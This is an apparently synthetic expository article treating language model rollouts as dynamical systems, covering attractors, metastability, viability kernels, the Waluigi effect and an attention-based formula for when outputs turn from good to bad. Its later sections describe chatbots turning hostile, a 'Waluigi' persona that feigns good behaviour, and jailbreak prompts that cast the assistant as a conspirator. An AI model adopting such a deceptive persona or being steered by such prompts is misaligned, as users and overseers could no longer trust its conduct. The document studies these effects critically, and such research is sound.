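# Attractors, basins and recovery in language model rollouts

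## Dynamical systems ideas and how text generation fits them

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To produce text, a program runs the model, picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. An answer, a conversation or an AI agent's series of actions takes hundreds or thousands of these steps. A complete sequence of steps is called a rollout.

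A rollout changes step by step under a fixed rule, because each output becomes part of the next input. Dynamical systems theory is the mathematics of such processes, and engineers have built on it a theory of safe control for machines such as robots and aircraft. Researchers now use terms from both theories to describe language models, for instance when they write that a conversation has fallen into an attractor. These terms imply predictions. For example, a system should return to its attractor after a small push if it stays within the basin of attraction, but not if it leaves. Whether those predictions hold for generated text depends on how researchers define the terms and how the program picks each token.

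### Producing text one token at a time

A model's context window is the text it can take in at once, and it has a maximum length. In the simplest setup, which much of the theory assumes, the program drops the oldest token whenever it adds a new one to a full window, and the dropped token has no further influence.

For each token i the model computes a score z_i, the logit. The program converts logits into probabilities with a formula known as the softmax:

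p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the sampling temperature, a setting outside the model. If two candidate tokens have logits 2 and 0, their probabilities are 88% and 12% at T = 1, 98% and 2% at T = 0.5, and 73% and 27% at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 100%. Always picking that token is called greedy decoding. At any temperature above zero, every token in the vocabulary has a nonzero probability.

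Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its logits. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant that answers questions, declines some requests and keeps a fairly steady manner. The weights do not change while the model generates text, so if an assistant behaves well at the start of a conversation and badly ten thousand tokens later, the rule for generating each token is the same and only the text in the context window differs.

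### The basic terms, with a ball in a trough

A simple example of a dynamical system is a ball in a trough with two hollows and a hump between them. Syrup fills the trough, so the ball moves slowly downhill and never coasts. Its position is q, with the hollows at −1 and 1, the hump at 0 and the walls at −2 and 2.

The state of a system is whatever fixes what comes next, or the probabilities of what comes next. Here q is enough. Without the syrup the ball's speed would belong to the state as well. The transition rule gives the next state from the present one, and for this ball a suitable rule is

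next q = q + 0.1 × (q − q³).

A ball at 0.5 moves to 0.538, then to 0.576, and continues towards 1. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) uses the same double hollow to compare language models with mechanical systems.

A fixed point is a state that the rule leaves unchanged. This rule has three, at −1, 0 and 1. They differ in stability, meaning whether a small displacement shrinks or grows. Near the bottom of either hollow, each step multiplies the displacement by 0.8, so it dies away. Near the top of the hump, each step multiplies it by 1.1, so it grows. The slope of each hollow pushes the ball back towards the bottom, and this restoring force gets stronger as the ball moves away, at least for small distances.

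An attractor is a set of states that the system moves toward from nearby starting points and returns to after small disturbances. Its basin of attraction is the set of all starting states that end up there. Each hollow in the trough is an attractor, and the hump separates their basins. An attractor can also be a repeating cycle of states. If someone rocks the trough to a steady beat, the ball settles into a path that it retraces with every beat. In Farid's simulation of a rocked ball without syrup, gentle rocking gives a smooth boundary between the two basins, but stronger rocking breaks it into interleaved bands, so that a tiny difference at the start decides where the ball goes.

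A perturbation is a deliberate disturbance, such as a poke with a finger. If the poke leaves the ball on its own side of the hump, the ball recovers, meaning it returns to where it was and stays there. If the poke pushes it over the hump, it settles on the other side.

Tilting the trough shows hysteresis, which means that the ball's position depends on past tilts as well as the current one. A constant h added inside the brackets of the rule represents a tilt to the right. A ball in the left hollow stays there as h rises, until h reaches about 0.385, when the left hollow disappears and the ball slides across. When the tilt returns to zero, the left hollow reappears, but the ball remains on the right.

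If the trough is shaken at random, a run of kicks in the same direction eventually takes the ball over the hump, so neither hollow holds it forever. Each hollow is now a metastable set, a region that a random process stays in for a long time but eventually leaves. The average wait before the ball leaves grows in proportion to exp(barrier height / noise strength), a classical result that Farid takes from the physicist Hendrik Kramers. Halving the noise strength squares this exponential factor. Under weak noise, the ball can therefore look exactly like a ball in a true basin for as long as anyone watches it.

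### Weights, layers and text

Researchers use these terms about language models in three separate settings, and a result in one does not directly apply to the others.

During training, the state is the set of weights, and each training step moves it. Attractors are places where the training error is low and the weights settle. Farid compares the process to a marble sliding down a landscape, and cites evidence that the valley it reaches depends on the step size and the number of examples per step.

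Within a single run of the model, the state is the set of activations, the internal numbers that each layer passes to the next, and the layers serve as time steps. Chytas and Singh (2026), in *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, found that questions about Gandalf and about Mount Doom, which share almost no words, produce nearly identical activations at layer 24 of the open model Llama 3.1 8B. They call a point where activations converge in this way a concept attractor. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, reported attractor-like movement in the lower layers of the same model. This usage is difficult, as Farid points out, because a model has only between 6 and about 100 layers. Attractors are defined by long-run behavior, so the definition needs a short-run substitute when the process stops after 32 steps, as it does in Llama 3.1 8B.

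Research on successive text is the youngest of the three areas. It treats the text itself as the state and counts time in tokens, turns or actions. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026), for example, studies loops in which a model's output repeatedly becomes its next input. Farid's survey of about 200 papers grades each borrowed concept as proved, measured or conjectured. It counts repetition loops in generated text as measured cycles. It grades two other ideas as only conjectures: that some prompts lie in the basin of a loop and others do not, and that a long coherent stretch before a drift is a metastable state.

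### Why sampled text has no strict basins

A Markov chain is a random process in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state. Text generation with a fixed context window is a Markov chain if the state is the entire content of the window. Earlier turns of a conversation are then part of the present state, so the term hysteresis needs care when applied to language models. Any model that uses its context gives different answers to the same question after different conversations, so this alone is not evidence of two attractors.

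*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) describes generation as a Markov chain for simple models that look only at the last few tokens. Those tokens are the state, and each step appends a new token and drops the oldest. If every context can eventually lead to every other, and the chain does not cycle with a fixed period, it has exactly one stationary distribution, which gives the long-run share of each context. The frequencies along any single run converge to these shares.

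Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) proved in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* that a language model with a fixed window and a temperature above zero meets these conditions. If the window holds K tokens, the model can get from any full window to any other in K steps by sampling the target's tokens in order, because every token has a positive probability at every step. For example, with a vocabulary of 0 and 1 and a window of three tokens, 000 can become 101 by way of 001 and 010. The chain also has no fixed period, because a window that consists of one repeated token can be followed by itself.

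Any full window can therefore eventually follow any other, and there is a single long-run distribution whatever the prompt was. A basin groups starting points by where they end up. Here the set of all full windows is the only attractor and every starting point lies in its basin, so basins can't be used to tell good behaviour from bad. Metastable sets can still exist. For example, a model may produce polite, accurate text for a very long time and then leave that region, and it may later come back.

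The theorem gives almost no information about how long text generation takes to approach its long-run distribution. Zekri and colleagues show that the gap between the present distribution and the long-run one is multiplied by at most 1 − 2ε every K tokens, where K is the window length and ε is the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in K steps. With a vocabulary of V tokens there are V^K full windows, and the probabilities of reaching them add up to one, so ε cannot exceed 1/V^K. For 50,000 tokens and a window of 1,000, that limit is one divided by a number with about 4,700 digits. The actual approach may be far quicker than the theorem guarantees, but the guaranteed time is too long for anyone to observe.

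They trained a small network on a string of 40 zeros and ones, with a context window of three, and read off all of its transition probabilities. Temperature strongly affected how long the resulting chain took to reach its long-run distribution. It took about 300 steps at temperature 1 and about 30 at temperature 2, but at 0.2 it had not reached it after a million steps. Even with only eight possible full windows, a low temperature made the starting point matter for longer than any practical run.

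Sana and Wolf (2026), in *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models*, proved a similar contrast for a different kind of generation, in which a program repeatedly blanks out one token of a text and has the model fill it in again. At high temperature, if the tokens do not influence one another too much, the text loses all trace of its starting point in a number of steps that grows only slightly faster than its length. At low temperature, under a condition on how clearly the model favours some tokens over others, the text takes exponentially long to escape from what they call semantic basins. These basins are metastable sets in the strict terminology, because the text does eventually escape.

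### Where the argument fails

The result assumes that each token is sampled at random, that every token has a nonzero probability, that generation never stops and that the context window has a fixed length. Real systems sometimes violate each of these assumptions.

Greedy decoding removes the randomness. With a fixed window there are finitely many states, so a deterministic rule must eventually revisit a window, after which the text repeats forever. Strict attractors and basins therefore exist in this case. The number of possible windows is too large for this argument to give a useful bound on when repetition starts, yet loops appear early. Farid decoded 320 tokens greedily from each of 40 prompts with two small models, GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, and in each model 37 of the 40 runs ended in a loop, typically about 22 tokens long. In practice, even greedy decoding is not fully deterministic. *Chaos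 in reason* (2026) cites work in which the grouping of requests on a graphics processor, together with rounding errors, made outputs diverge.

Truncated sampling gives some tokens a probability of exactly zero, so some windows may no longer be reachable from others. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p or nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, worked out when this makes a model repeat a text forever. With a top-p threshold above one half, the repeated token is the only candidate exactly when its probability reaches the threshold. If that holds at every position from some repetition onwards, the loop is locked and never ends. They fed eleven open models sentences and other short passages repeated up to 200 times. With a threshold of 0.9, between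 71% and 100% of the passages had locked by the last ten repetitions, depending on the model and the type of text, compared with none under pure temperature sampling.

Many deployed systems truncate, so the theorem's single long-run distribution does not always hold in practice. Even in those systems, a broad pattern of behaviour, such as a hostile manner, is not necessarily a strict attractor. A loop is inescapable because each position in it has only one permitted continuation. A broad pattern usually has many, and would be inescapable only if none of them ever led out of it.

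An end-of-text token puts the rollout in an absorbing state, which a process cannot leave once it has entered. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, showed that if the model's internal values stay within bounds, the stop token has at least some fixed positive probability ξ at every step. The chance of still running after t steps is then at most (1 − ξ)^t, which goes to zero. The rollout therefore eventually stops with probability 1, and the interesting questions concern its behavior before then. Welleck et al. also proved that greedy, top-k and nucleus decoding can exclude the stop token at every step, so a rollout can continue forever even when the model's own probabilities guarantee an ending.

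Until the window is full, the context only grows, so a state with 500 tokens leads to one with 501. Zekri and colleagues classify all windows shorter than the maximum as transient, meaning that the process never returns to them after leaving. A conversation that ends before its window fills passes only through transient states, so the theorem on long-run behavior does not describe it. Farid concludes that claims about loops and attractors in growing text concern only the recent tokens. In the loops of the 320-token experiment, for example, the latest tokens repeat while the full state keeps getting longer.

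A partial description of a system's state can mislead, whether it covers the text or the internal representations. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) studies an artificial form of generation that involves no random choice and feeds a continuous blend of tokens back into the model. This system has attractors in the strict sense. In one run, the most probable token at each step followed the same seven-token cycle for 2,000 steps while the underlying state was chaotic, with small differences growing at every step. *Stochastic Dynamics of Long-Horizon Generative Model* (2026) studies ordinary sampled text, tracking internal representations during generation from 1,000 varied prompts. In the open model Qwen2.5-3B, the distances between runs shrank considerably and then fluctuated around a level above zero. According to the paper, this implies neither that the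 texts converge nor that there is a unique attractor.

### Two regions and a short observation

A metastable set can be mistaken for a basin. Suppose, for example, that every state of a rollout is in one of two regions, A or B. At each step, a run in A has a 1% chance of moving to B, and a run in B has a 0.1% chance of moving to A.

Suppose a process moves between A and B, with a 0.01 chance of leaving A at each step and a 0.001 chance of leaving B. It stays in A for 100 steps on average and in B for 1,000. In the long run it spends 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.001), or 91%, of its time in B, wherever it began. If it starts in A, the chance that it is in B after n steps is 0.91 × (1 − 0.989^n).

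Runs spend only 9% of their time in A over the long run, but in runs of 50 steps A and B can look like two attractors, with A reasonably stable. Of the runs that start in A, 0.99^50, or 60%, never leave it in that time, and of those that start in B, 95% never leave. A looks stable because these runs are short. At 500 steps, about nine in ten of the runs that began in A are in B.

The example also shows why experiments on disturbed rollouts need a baseline. Two undisturbed runs that both start in A each have a 39% chance of being in B at step 50, so they are in different regions 47% of the time. This rate of disagreement through sampling alone is the stochastic floor, and a perturbation has a demonstrable effect only if it produces more disagreement than that. Runs can also return by chance. A run pushed from A into B comes back after 1,000 steps on average, although nothing in the example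 draws it back. To infer a restoring force, a researcher has to show that runs come back sooner than they would by chance, or that the pull grows with distance.

A model with two regions and constant rates simplifies real text. The chance of leaving a region usually depends on the exact state within it, and in repetition loops it falls as the repeats accumulate. In *Metastable Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2025) analyse a model of step-by-step reasoning in which easy steps connect statements within a cluster and rare, hard steps lead from one cluster to another. They note that the moves between clusters do not in general form a Markov chain, because the next move can depend on more than the current cluster. A fitted table of transition rates between "good" and "bad" behaviour has the same limitation.

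The committor probability avoids much of this loss, because it belongs to an individual state. It is the chance, from that state, of reaching one outcome before another. Add a stop token to the example, so that a run in A has a 1% chance per step of moving to B and a 0.5% chance of ending. Let c be the chance that a run now in A reaches B before it ends. In one step it either crosses, ends, or stays where it was with the same prospects, so

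c = 0.01 + 0.985c, which gives c = 0.01 / 0.015 = 2/3.

A state in A, perhaps a half-written sentence, might lead to B at the next step half the time and back to ordinary A otherwise. Its committor would be 0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3, or 5/6. A classifier that only sorts text into A and B would give this state the same label as an ordinary state in A, though this one is more likely to reach B.

A researcher can estimate a committor by generating many continuations from the same text and counting outcomes. A hundred continuations are enough to estimate a value near 2/3 to within about nine percentage points. In a deterministic system with two attractors, the committor is 1 throughout one basin and 0 throughout the other. Kim and colleagues define metastability with probabilities of the same form. They choose one representative state from each cluster and compare two probabilities. The first is the probability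 that a run starting at one representative reaches another before returning to its starting point. The second is the probability that a run starting at any other state reaches a representative before returning to its starting point. They require the first to be far smaller than the second.

### Viability kernels

A committor, like a basin, describes what a system will do, while safe control is concerned with what it could do if someone chose its actions well. The viability kernel is the largest set of states from which some choice of actions avoids failure forever.

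*A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr et al., 2019) explains the idea with a toy spaceship hovering above the ground, where gravity gets stronger lower down. At each step the ship can fire its thrusters at one of two levels or fall. It has five possible states, and state 5 is the crash. From states 1, 2 and 3 the ship can stay up indefinitely, so these three form the kernel. In state 3 only one action keeps it up, and it can never climb back to state 1 or 2. In state 4 the ship is still in the air with working engines, but no action can prevent the crash, so this state lies outside the kernel.

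Because of states like this one, a rule against actions that cause immediate failure is not enough. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) point out in *Safe Value Functions* that a controller following such a rule can reach a state where it has no permitted action left. For example, a ship in state 3 that avoided only state 5 could drift into state 4 without breaking the rule.

*Beyond Basins of Attraction* (Heim and Spröwitz, 2018) gives a procedure for finding the kernel by trimming. It starts with every state-action pair that does not fail at once, removes the pairs that lead to a state with no pairs left, and repeats the removal until nothing changes. For the spaceship, every action in state 4 leads to the crash, so state 4 has no pairs at the start. The next pass removes the actions that lead into state 4, which leaves state 3 with only the one action that avoids the crash, and the trimming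 stops.

The spaceship also shows how a viability kernel differs from a basin. If the ship never fires its thrusters, it crashes from all five starting states, so all five are in the basin of the crash, but three of them are also in the viability kernel. The basin depends on the system's present rule, while the kernel depends on the best that any rule could achieve with the available actions.

Heim and Spröwitz make the same point with a simulated runner on a springy leg. When the leg always lands at the same angle, steady running is stable only for a narrow range of angles, and each stable gait has a limited basin. When a controller can choose the angle before each landing, many states outside those basins are safe. The runner can then recover from a stumble that takes it out of a basin, provided the controller adjusts the angle.

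A language model's basins and metastable sets depend on its weights, temperature and truncation rule. A viability kernel is defined for a set of options, and its size depends heavily on what those options include and what counts as failure. If ending the rollout is always possible and safe, every state that has not yet failed is viable, so the kernel adds no information. It becomes informative when stopping does not undo the damage, as when an agent has deleted one copy of a database before writing the other. Researchers have tried to find such boundaries from data by learning safe sets for language models and by fitting absorbing chains to records of agents.

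The two ideas differ even more under random sampling. In a chain where any full window can eventually follow any other, a rollout that never stops visits all of them. If any of those windows count as failure, the model eventually fails from every starting point, even deep inside a kernel where a safe choice was available at each step. Avoiding failure forever requires a mechanism that removes unsafe choices before the program samples.

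## Two theories that predict a turn from good to bad behaviour

Two theories use the idea of an attractor to predict that a well-behaved rollout will turn bad. The Waluigi effect (2023) treats it as unsettled whether a chatbot is playing a good character or a bad one pretending to be good. The other theory, from two 2026 physics papers, gives a formula for how many good statements a model produces before its first bad one.

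### The Waluigi effect

Cleo Nardo's theory about chatbots takes two names from Nintendo's Mario games, Luigi and his scheming counterpart Waluigi. It builds on simulator theory, the view that a language model continues a text by imitating whatever could have written it, including fictional characters.

Nardo made two separate claims. The first, as described in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), is that training a model towards a property such as helpfulness can make the opposite property easier to elicit. One proposed reason is that a detailed character takes a lot of information to specify, but reversing a few parts of that description is enough to specify its opposite. Another is that when a story dwells on a rule, a character usually goes on to break it. The 2025 paper models the effect by treating the network's output distribution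 as a combination of several subagents, and examines how these change when training constrains the whole. This claim could be true even if a model's behaviour never changed during a conversation.

The second claim concerns rollouts, and *Research report incorrectness cascades corrected* summarises the argument. The model's next output is a mixture of what two characters would write: Luigi, who always behaves well, and Waluigi, who is willing to behave badly but may pretend to be Luigi. The model treats the conversation so far as evidence about which of them is speaking. Good behaviour never rules out Waluigi, because he may be pretending, but a single bad act permanently rules out Luigi. Nardo concluded that a long enough conversation ends with Waluigi, and that "a single line of dialogue" can trigger the change. Waluigi would then be an attractor, with every well-behaved conversation in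 its basin.

Nardo's main observations came from Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. In a collection of transcripts, the bot turned rude or hostile, and Nardo found no case in which it turned friendly again. People had collected those transcripts because the bot misbehaved, so they are weak evidence of how often it misbehaved or recovered.

### What a mixture of characters predicts

Nardo's argument shows that an exposed Waluigi stays exposed. Whether exposure is likely is a separate question, and a short calculation answers it. Let w be the weight of the bad character in the mixture, and let g(x) and b(x) be the probabilities that the good and bad characters would write the reply x. The model produces x with probability

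p(x) = (1 − w) × g(x) + w × b(x).

Once x is in the context, Bayes' rule gives the new weight, w × b(x) / p(x). To find its expected value, multiply by the probability of each reply and add:

Σ p(x) × w × b(x) / p(x) = w × Σ b(x) = w.

The expected weight after any reply equals the weight before it. Large jumps towards Waluigi are rare, and small moves towards Luigi in all the other runs balance them exactly.

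Suppose the bad character, Waluigi, starts with a weight of 5% and misbehaves in 10% of its turns, while the good character, Luigi, never misbehaves. The first reply is bad with probability 0.5%, in which case Waluigi's weight jumps to 100%. If the reply is good, the weight falls to 4.52%, and after 20 good replies it is 0.64%. Good behaviour is therefore evidence for Luigi, because Waluigi would probably have misbehaved by then, but it is never proof. At most 5% of runs can ever contain a bad reply, because a bad reply raises the weight to 100% and the average weight over all runs stays at 5%.

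In a looser version of the theory, the good character also behaves badly occasionally, so no single act is decisive. The chance that the weight on the bad character ever reaches a given level is then at most the starting weight divided by that level. If the weight starts at 5%, at most one run in ten ever reaches 50%, where the two characters are equally likely.

The prediction is different if the model can switch from good to bad but not back. *Research report incorrectness cascades corrected* gives an example, adapted from Nardo's *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, in which typical text leads to unusual text 1% of the time and unusual text always leads to more unusual text. The share of runs that have switched after n turns is then 1 − 0.99^n.

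| Turns | Runs exposed, mixture with 5% prior | Runs switched, 1% per turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 1% |
| 20 | 4.4% | 18% |
| 100 | 5.0% | 63% |
| 500 | 5.0% | 99% |

Nardo's conclusion follows from the switching model, but the argument about evidence applies to the mixture. An experiment could distinguish the two models by running the same opening many times and recording when each run first misbehaves. Under one-way switching, the risk at each turn stays the same however long the run has behaved well, whereas in the mixture it falls towards zero. Every run has to use the same opening because, if risky and safe openings were pooled, the risky ones would drop out first and the risk would appear to fall even under switching.

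### Limited memory and low temperature

The calculation assumes that the whole conversation fits in the model's context window. If it doesn't, old good behaviour drops out of the window, so the weight of the bad character can't fall indefinitely. Critics and defenders of the theory both noticed this in 2023, and it means that part of Nardo's conclusion still holds. If the window in the example above holds 20 turns, the weight never falls below 0.64%, and the risk of bad behaviour on each turn stays at 0.064% or more. At that minimum risk, about half of all runs contain bad behaviour within a thousand turns, and every run eventually does.

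The model also forgets bad turns. After a bad turn, it writes as Waluigi, who behaves well in 90% of turns. It takes 72 turns on average to get the 20 good turns in a row that push the bad one out of the window, and the weight on Waluigi then drops back to 0.64%. In the long run, the window contains a bad turn 4.4% of the time, which equals the share of fresh runs that have a bad turn in their first 20 turns. A short memory therefore ensures that every run eventually misbehaves, but it does not make misbehaviour more common overall. The theory predicts an attractor only if Waluigi is also assumed to stop pretending once exposed. Even then, the bad region would be only metastable at any temperature above zero.

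The result also holds only if the program samples from the mixture unchanged, at a temperature of 1. If each turn were a single choice between a good and a bad reply, a temperature of 0.5 would cut the risk on the first turn from 0.5% to about 0.0025%. A model might also update the mixture weights badly, for instance by responding fully to one dramatic act but failing to accumulate many small pieces of evidence for good character. That would produce a real drift towards Waluigi, but this is an empirical claim about a particular model, not a consequence of the asymmetry between the two characters.

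### What user messages change

The result also depends on the model writing all of the text itself. A user's message does not come from the model's mixture, so it can change the expected weight. Suppose a user sends messages that are three times as likely in a conversation with Waluigi as in one with Luigi. Each message triples the odds of Waluigi, which start at 1 to 19. Waluigi's weight rises from 5% to 14% after one message, 32% after two and 59% after three, before the model has done anything wrong.

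Many jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training, fit this description. A user who writes as a fellow conspirator supplies evidence that the assistant is a conspirator too. A user can also push the weight back down in the same way. Neither case requires an attractor, since the model is responding to its input as any text predictor would. If users' messages were typical of what the mixture predicts, the expected weight would again stay at 5%. The theory therefore gives much more reason to expect bad behaviour when users push towards it than when a conversation is merely long.

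### Tests with wrong answers

A researcher can test the attractor claim by dividing texts into safe and unsafe regions. They can then check whether rollouts move from one region to the other, whether rollouts that enter the unsafe region stay there, and which inserted texts make rollouts cross in either direction.

*Research report incorrectness cascades corrected* tested a simple version with factual errors instead of unsafe behaviour. The model was GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had tuned as a chat assistant. Each question offered a choice of two words, such as "red" or "blue" for the colour of apples. Before the final question, the prompt contained between zero and ten earlier questions, each with a wrong answer attributed to the assistant. The experiment combined these histories with ten versions of the instructions and ran each combination that contained a wrong answer 100 times at temperature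 1.

With seven of the ten instructions, the model almost never erred after one or two wrong answers, but its error rate then climbed steadily to around 70% after ten wrong answers. Two other instructions told the model either to match the accuracy of its previous answers or to choose at the start between being a Luigi, who is always right, and a Waluigi, who is always wrong. With these two, the error rate exceeded 90% after four or more wrong answers. The last instruction was to answer incorrectly, and the model did so more than 95% of the time regardless of its previous answers. Telling the model that it had an IQ of 100, 150, 200 or 1,000 did not significantly change the effect of earlier errors, although Nardo had suggested that exaggerated praise would make a collapse more likely.

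The error rate jumped after the first wrong answer only when the instructions effectively told the model to be consistent. If one bad act were decisive, it should have jumped with the seven ordinary instructions too. With those, at least three wrong answers had to be in the context before the error rate passed 10%. A run that starts with no wrong answers would therefore make its first three errors in a row at most once in a thousand attempts. The report interprets the gradual rise as a sign that the model starts with a strong expectation of correct answers, which contrary evidence slowly weakens. It also suggests that answering correctly might be a stable equilibrium to which the model returns after small disturbances.

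The experiment can't distinguish between those readings, because the model answered only one question per prompt and the experimenter had written all the earlier errors. Testing whether errors cascade would require keeping the model's own answers in the context for many turns, which the author planned to do next.

An earlier version of the experiment gave the opposite result because of a programming mistake. *I was wrong simulator theory is real* explains that the code had labelled the wrong answers as system messages, which carry developers' instructions, instead of assistant messages. With the wrong label, the error rate stayed below 15% under every instruction except the one to answer incorrectly. So the model's response depends on who appears to have made the errors. A theory about characters would predict this, but it would also happen if the model simply continued each speaker's pattern.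 A commenter on the correction pointed out that, for results like these, simulator theory predicts nothing that the ordinary account of machine learning does not.

Evidence from other models is mixed. According to *Research report incorrectness cascades corrected*, Burns, Ye and colleagues found in 2022 that wrong answers in the prompt had little effect on most of the models they tried. *Early Results* tested whether GPT-4 would complete an equation falsely after a series of false ones. The later report gives an error rate of 38% in its preliminary work with false equations, even after 32 or 1,028 of them. These are all old models, and none of the tests concerns hostility or deception, which the theory was meant to explain.

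### Semiotic physics

Two months before the Waluigi post, Jan K published a more general attempt to treat generated text as a dynamical system. Jan K called this approach semiotic physics. Its aim is to find laws that describe how a model's text develops, much as the laws of motion describe how objects move. The growing text is the trajectory, and the model supplies the transition rule.

Jan K's main example is a coin flip, in which ada, a small OpenAI model, wrote a sequence of zeros and ones with all other tokens blocked. Any particular sequence of n fair flips has probability 1/2^n. For ada, the probability of the most likely sequence fell far more slowly with length, because after four or five identical results the model kept predicting the same digit. Jan K calls text that is hard to escape in this way an absorbing sequence, and calls a sequence an attractor if small changes to the starting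 text do not lead to substantially different continuations. This definition is weak because it does not require the text to return after a disturbance. A model that gives the same answer to several paraphrases of a question would satisfy it.

Readers showed that both of the original propositions were wrong as stated, and Jan K revised them in February 2023. According to the revised second proposition, the total probability of getting from one token to another over many steps depends on the single most likely path. A fair coin is a counterexample. The chance that the last of n flips is heads is one half, even though each sequence of flips has a probability of 1/2^n, because the number of possible paths doubles with every flip. Similarly, a model can be hostile in an enormous number of wordings, each of them very unlikely, so the probability of the most likely hostile text is a poor guide to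 the overall probability of hostility.

A broader objection is that dynamical systems theory is most useful where a simple rule generates complicated behaviour, as the law of gravity does for the planets. A language model's transition rule contains billions of learned numbers, and the text it produces may not be much more complicated than the rule. Studying the inside of the model could then be more informative than cataloguing its trajectories. *A note on semiotic physics*, written in support of the project, concedes the main point. In quantum mechanics a fairly simple operator acts on a vast state, whereas a language model is a vast operator acting on a small state. A one-line formula for the model's behaviour would mean that the model was surprisingly compressible.

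The objection is weaker when more of the computation happens across steps, as in today's long reasoning traces and agent runs. The rule might also be much simpler when stated in terms of meanings than in terms of tokens. Still, anyone who offers a short formula for when a model will misbehave has to show that the model is that compressible.

### A formula for the tipping point

Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, offer a formula for predicting a turn from good to bad behaviour. It concerns attention, the part of a language model that lets each token draw on earlier ones. The model represents tokens as vectors, or lists of numbers. Attention compares two vectors by their dot product, calculated by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The dot product is large when the vectors are long and point in similar directions.

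Their reduced model replaces the whole network with a single attention step, and tokens with a few types of content. B is a vector for desirable content, such as statements that the Earth is round, and D is a vector for undesirable content, such as statements that it is flat. P_1, P_2 and so on are the vectors of the items in the conversation so far. When the conversation contains only a neutral question, its single vector is A.

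At each step, attention forms a weighted average c of everything in the conversation. The weight of an item grows exponentially with its dot product with the latest item. The next output is B if c·B is larger than c·D, and D if c·D is larger. (This corresponds to greedy decoding.) After n good outputs the latest item is B, so before normalisation the average is

c = Σ_i exp(P_i·B / T_eff) × P_i + n × exp(B·B / T_eff) × B.

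T_eff is an effective temperature inside the attention step, separate from the sampling temperature, and depends on the size of the model's attention vectors. Setting c·D equal to c·B and solving for n gives the tipping point:

n* = Σ_i (P_i·B − P_i·D) × exp(P_i·B / T_eff) / [(B·D − B·B) × exp(B·B / T_eff)].

The number of good outputs before the first bad one is n*, rounded up to a whole number. The numerator measures how strongly the conversation favours B over D, and the denominator measures how far each further B pushes the average towards D.

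For a conversation that consists only of A, there are three cases. If A·D is larger than A·B, the first output is bad and n* is 0. If A·B is larger than A·D and B·D is larger than B·B, good outputs come first, but each one brings the change to bad output closer. If A·B is larger than A·D but B·D is smaller than B·B, the good output reinforces itself and the change never happens. Johnson and Huo describe B as a stable attractor in this case. After a change, the output stays bad if D·D is larger than D·B.

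The vectors that they use as an illustration are A = (0.4, −0.3), B = (0.8, 0) and D = (0.9, 0.5). The dot products are A·B = 0.32, A·D = 0.21, B·B = 0.64 and B·D = 0.72, which makes this the second case. With T_eff equal to 1,

n* = 0.11 × exp(0.32) / (0.08 × exp(0.64)) = 0.998,

which rounds up to 1. The model gives one good output and then turns bad, and since D·D is 1.06 it stays bad. The result is very close to a boundary. At T_eff = 8, the square root of the vector size of 64 that they quote for GPT-2, n* is 1.32 and the model gives two good outputs.

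Other content in the conversation moves the tipping point. The paper's example puts two items of type C between two copies of A. If C is (0.2, 0.2), which leans towards D, n* is 0.14 and the change still comes after one good output. If C is (−0.2, −0.2), n* is 3.35 and the change comes after four good outputs. The paper proposes using this as a method of control, by inserting content that moves the change beyond the end of the conversation.

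### The role of vector length

A delayed change requires B·D to be larger than B·B, so that good content resembles bad content more than it resembles itself. This is impossible if B and D have equal length, because a vector's dot product with another vector of the same length can't exceed its dot product with itself. D therefore has to be longer than B. In the example, D has length 1.03 and B has length 0.8. Shortening D to 0.8 without changing its direction lowers B·D to 0.56, which is less than B·B (0.64), so the good output continues forever.

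Real models rescale vectors before attention compares them, a step known as layer normalisation, and then multiply them by learned matrices. Johnson and Huo instead compute n* from unscaled vectors in the model's second-to-last layer. They argue that the missing components shift the tipping point without removing it. Johnson and Huo (2026) tested this in their second paper, *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, by passing the vectors through a complete transformer block, the repeating unit of a language model, with 50 random settings. All 50 produced bad output within 12 steps, after 5.1 steps on average, compared with 4 in the reduced model. But the attention matrices in these blocks were the reduced model's own plus a little noise, so the test shows that the result survives small changes to the reduced model, but not that trained matrices behave the same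 way.

### Tests on small models

In the first paper, Johnson and Huo tested six models with 124 to 410 million parameters, including GPT-2 and small models from the Pythia and OPT families. They asked each model whether the Earth is flat, whether vaccines are dangerous and whether it is fun to hurt people, with the capital of France as a control question. B and D were each an average over six example phrases. Johnson and Huo did not fit any coefficients to the outcomes, but they did choose the phrases, the layer and the prediction rule. Vectors from the first layer gave wrong predictions.

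Their comparison of predicted and observed tipping points is partly circular. They let the model generate one token and predict n* = 0 if the lengthened text has a larger dot product with D than with B. They observe n* = 0 when the same text passes the same test. The prediction and the observation are therefore the same measurement for immediate changes, which are most of the cases.

The independent check used the meaning of the output. Anthropic's model Claude labelled every sentence as good or bad in a 300-token output for each model and question, and its labels agreed with the authors' manual ones. The geometric test matched the sentence labels in 16 of the 18 cases outside the control question, while always predicting an immediate change would have matched them in 13. Both of the test's failures involved negation. The model's vectors for "The Earth is not flat" and "The Earth is flat"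 are close together.

The paper reports a p-value of 0.0007 for the 16 matches in 18 cases, but this compares the method with a coin toss. Always predicting an immediate change would have matched 13 cases, three fewer than the method. A method with that average accuracy would match 16 or more about 9% of the time. The 18 cases are also not independent, because they come from only three questions and six similar models.

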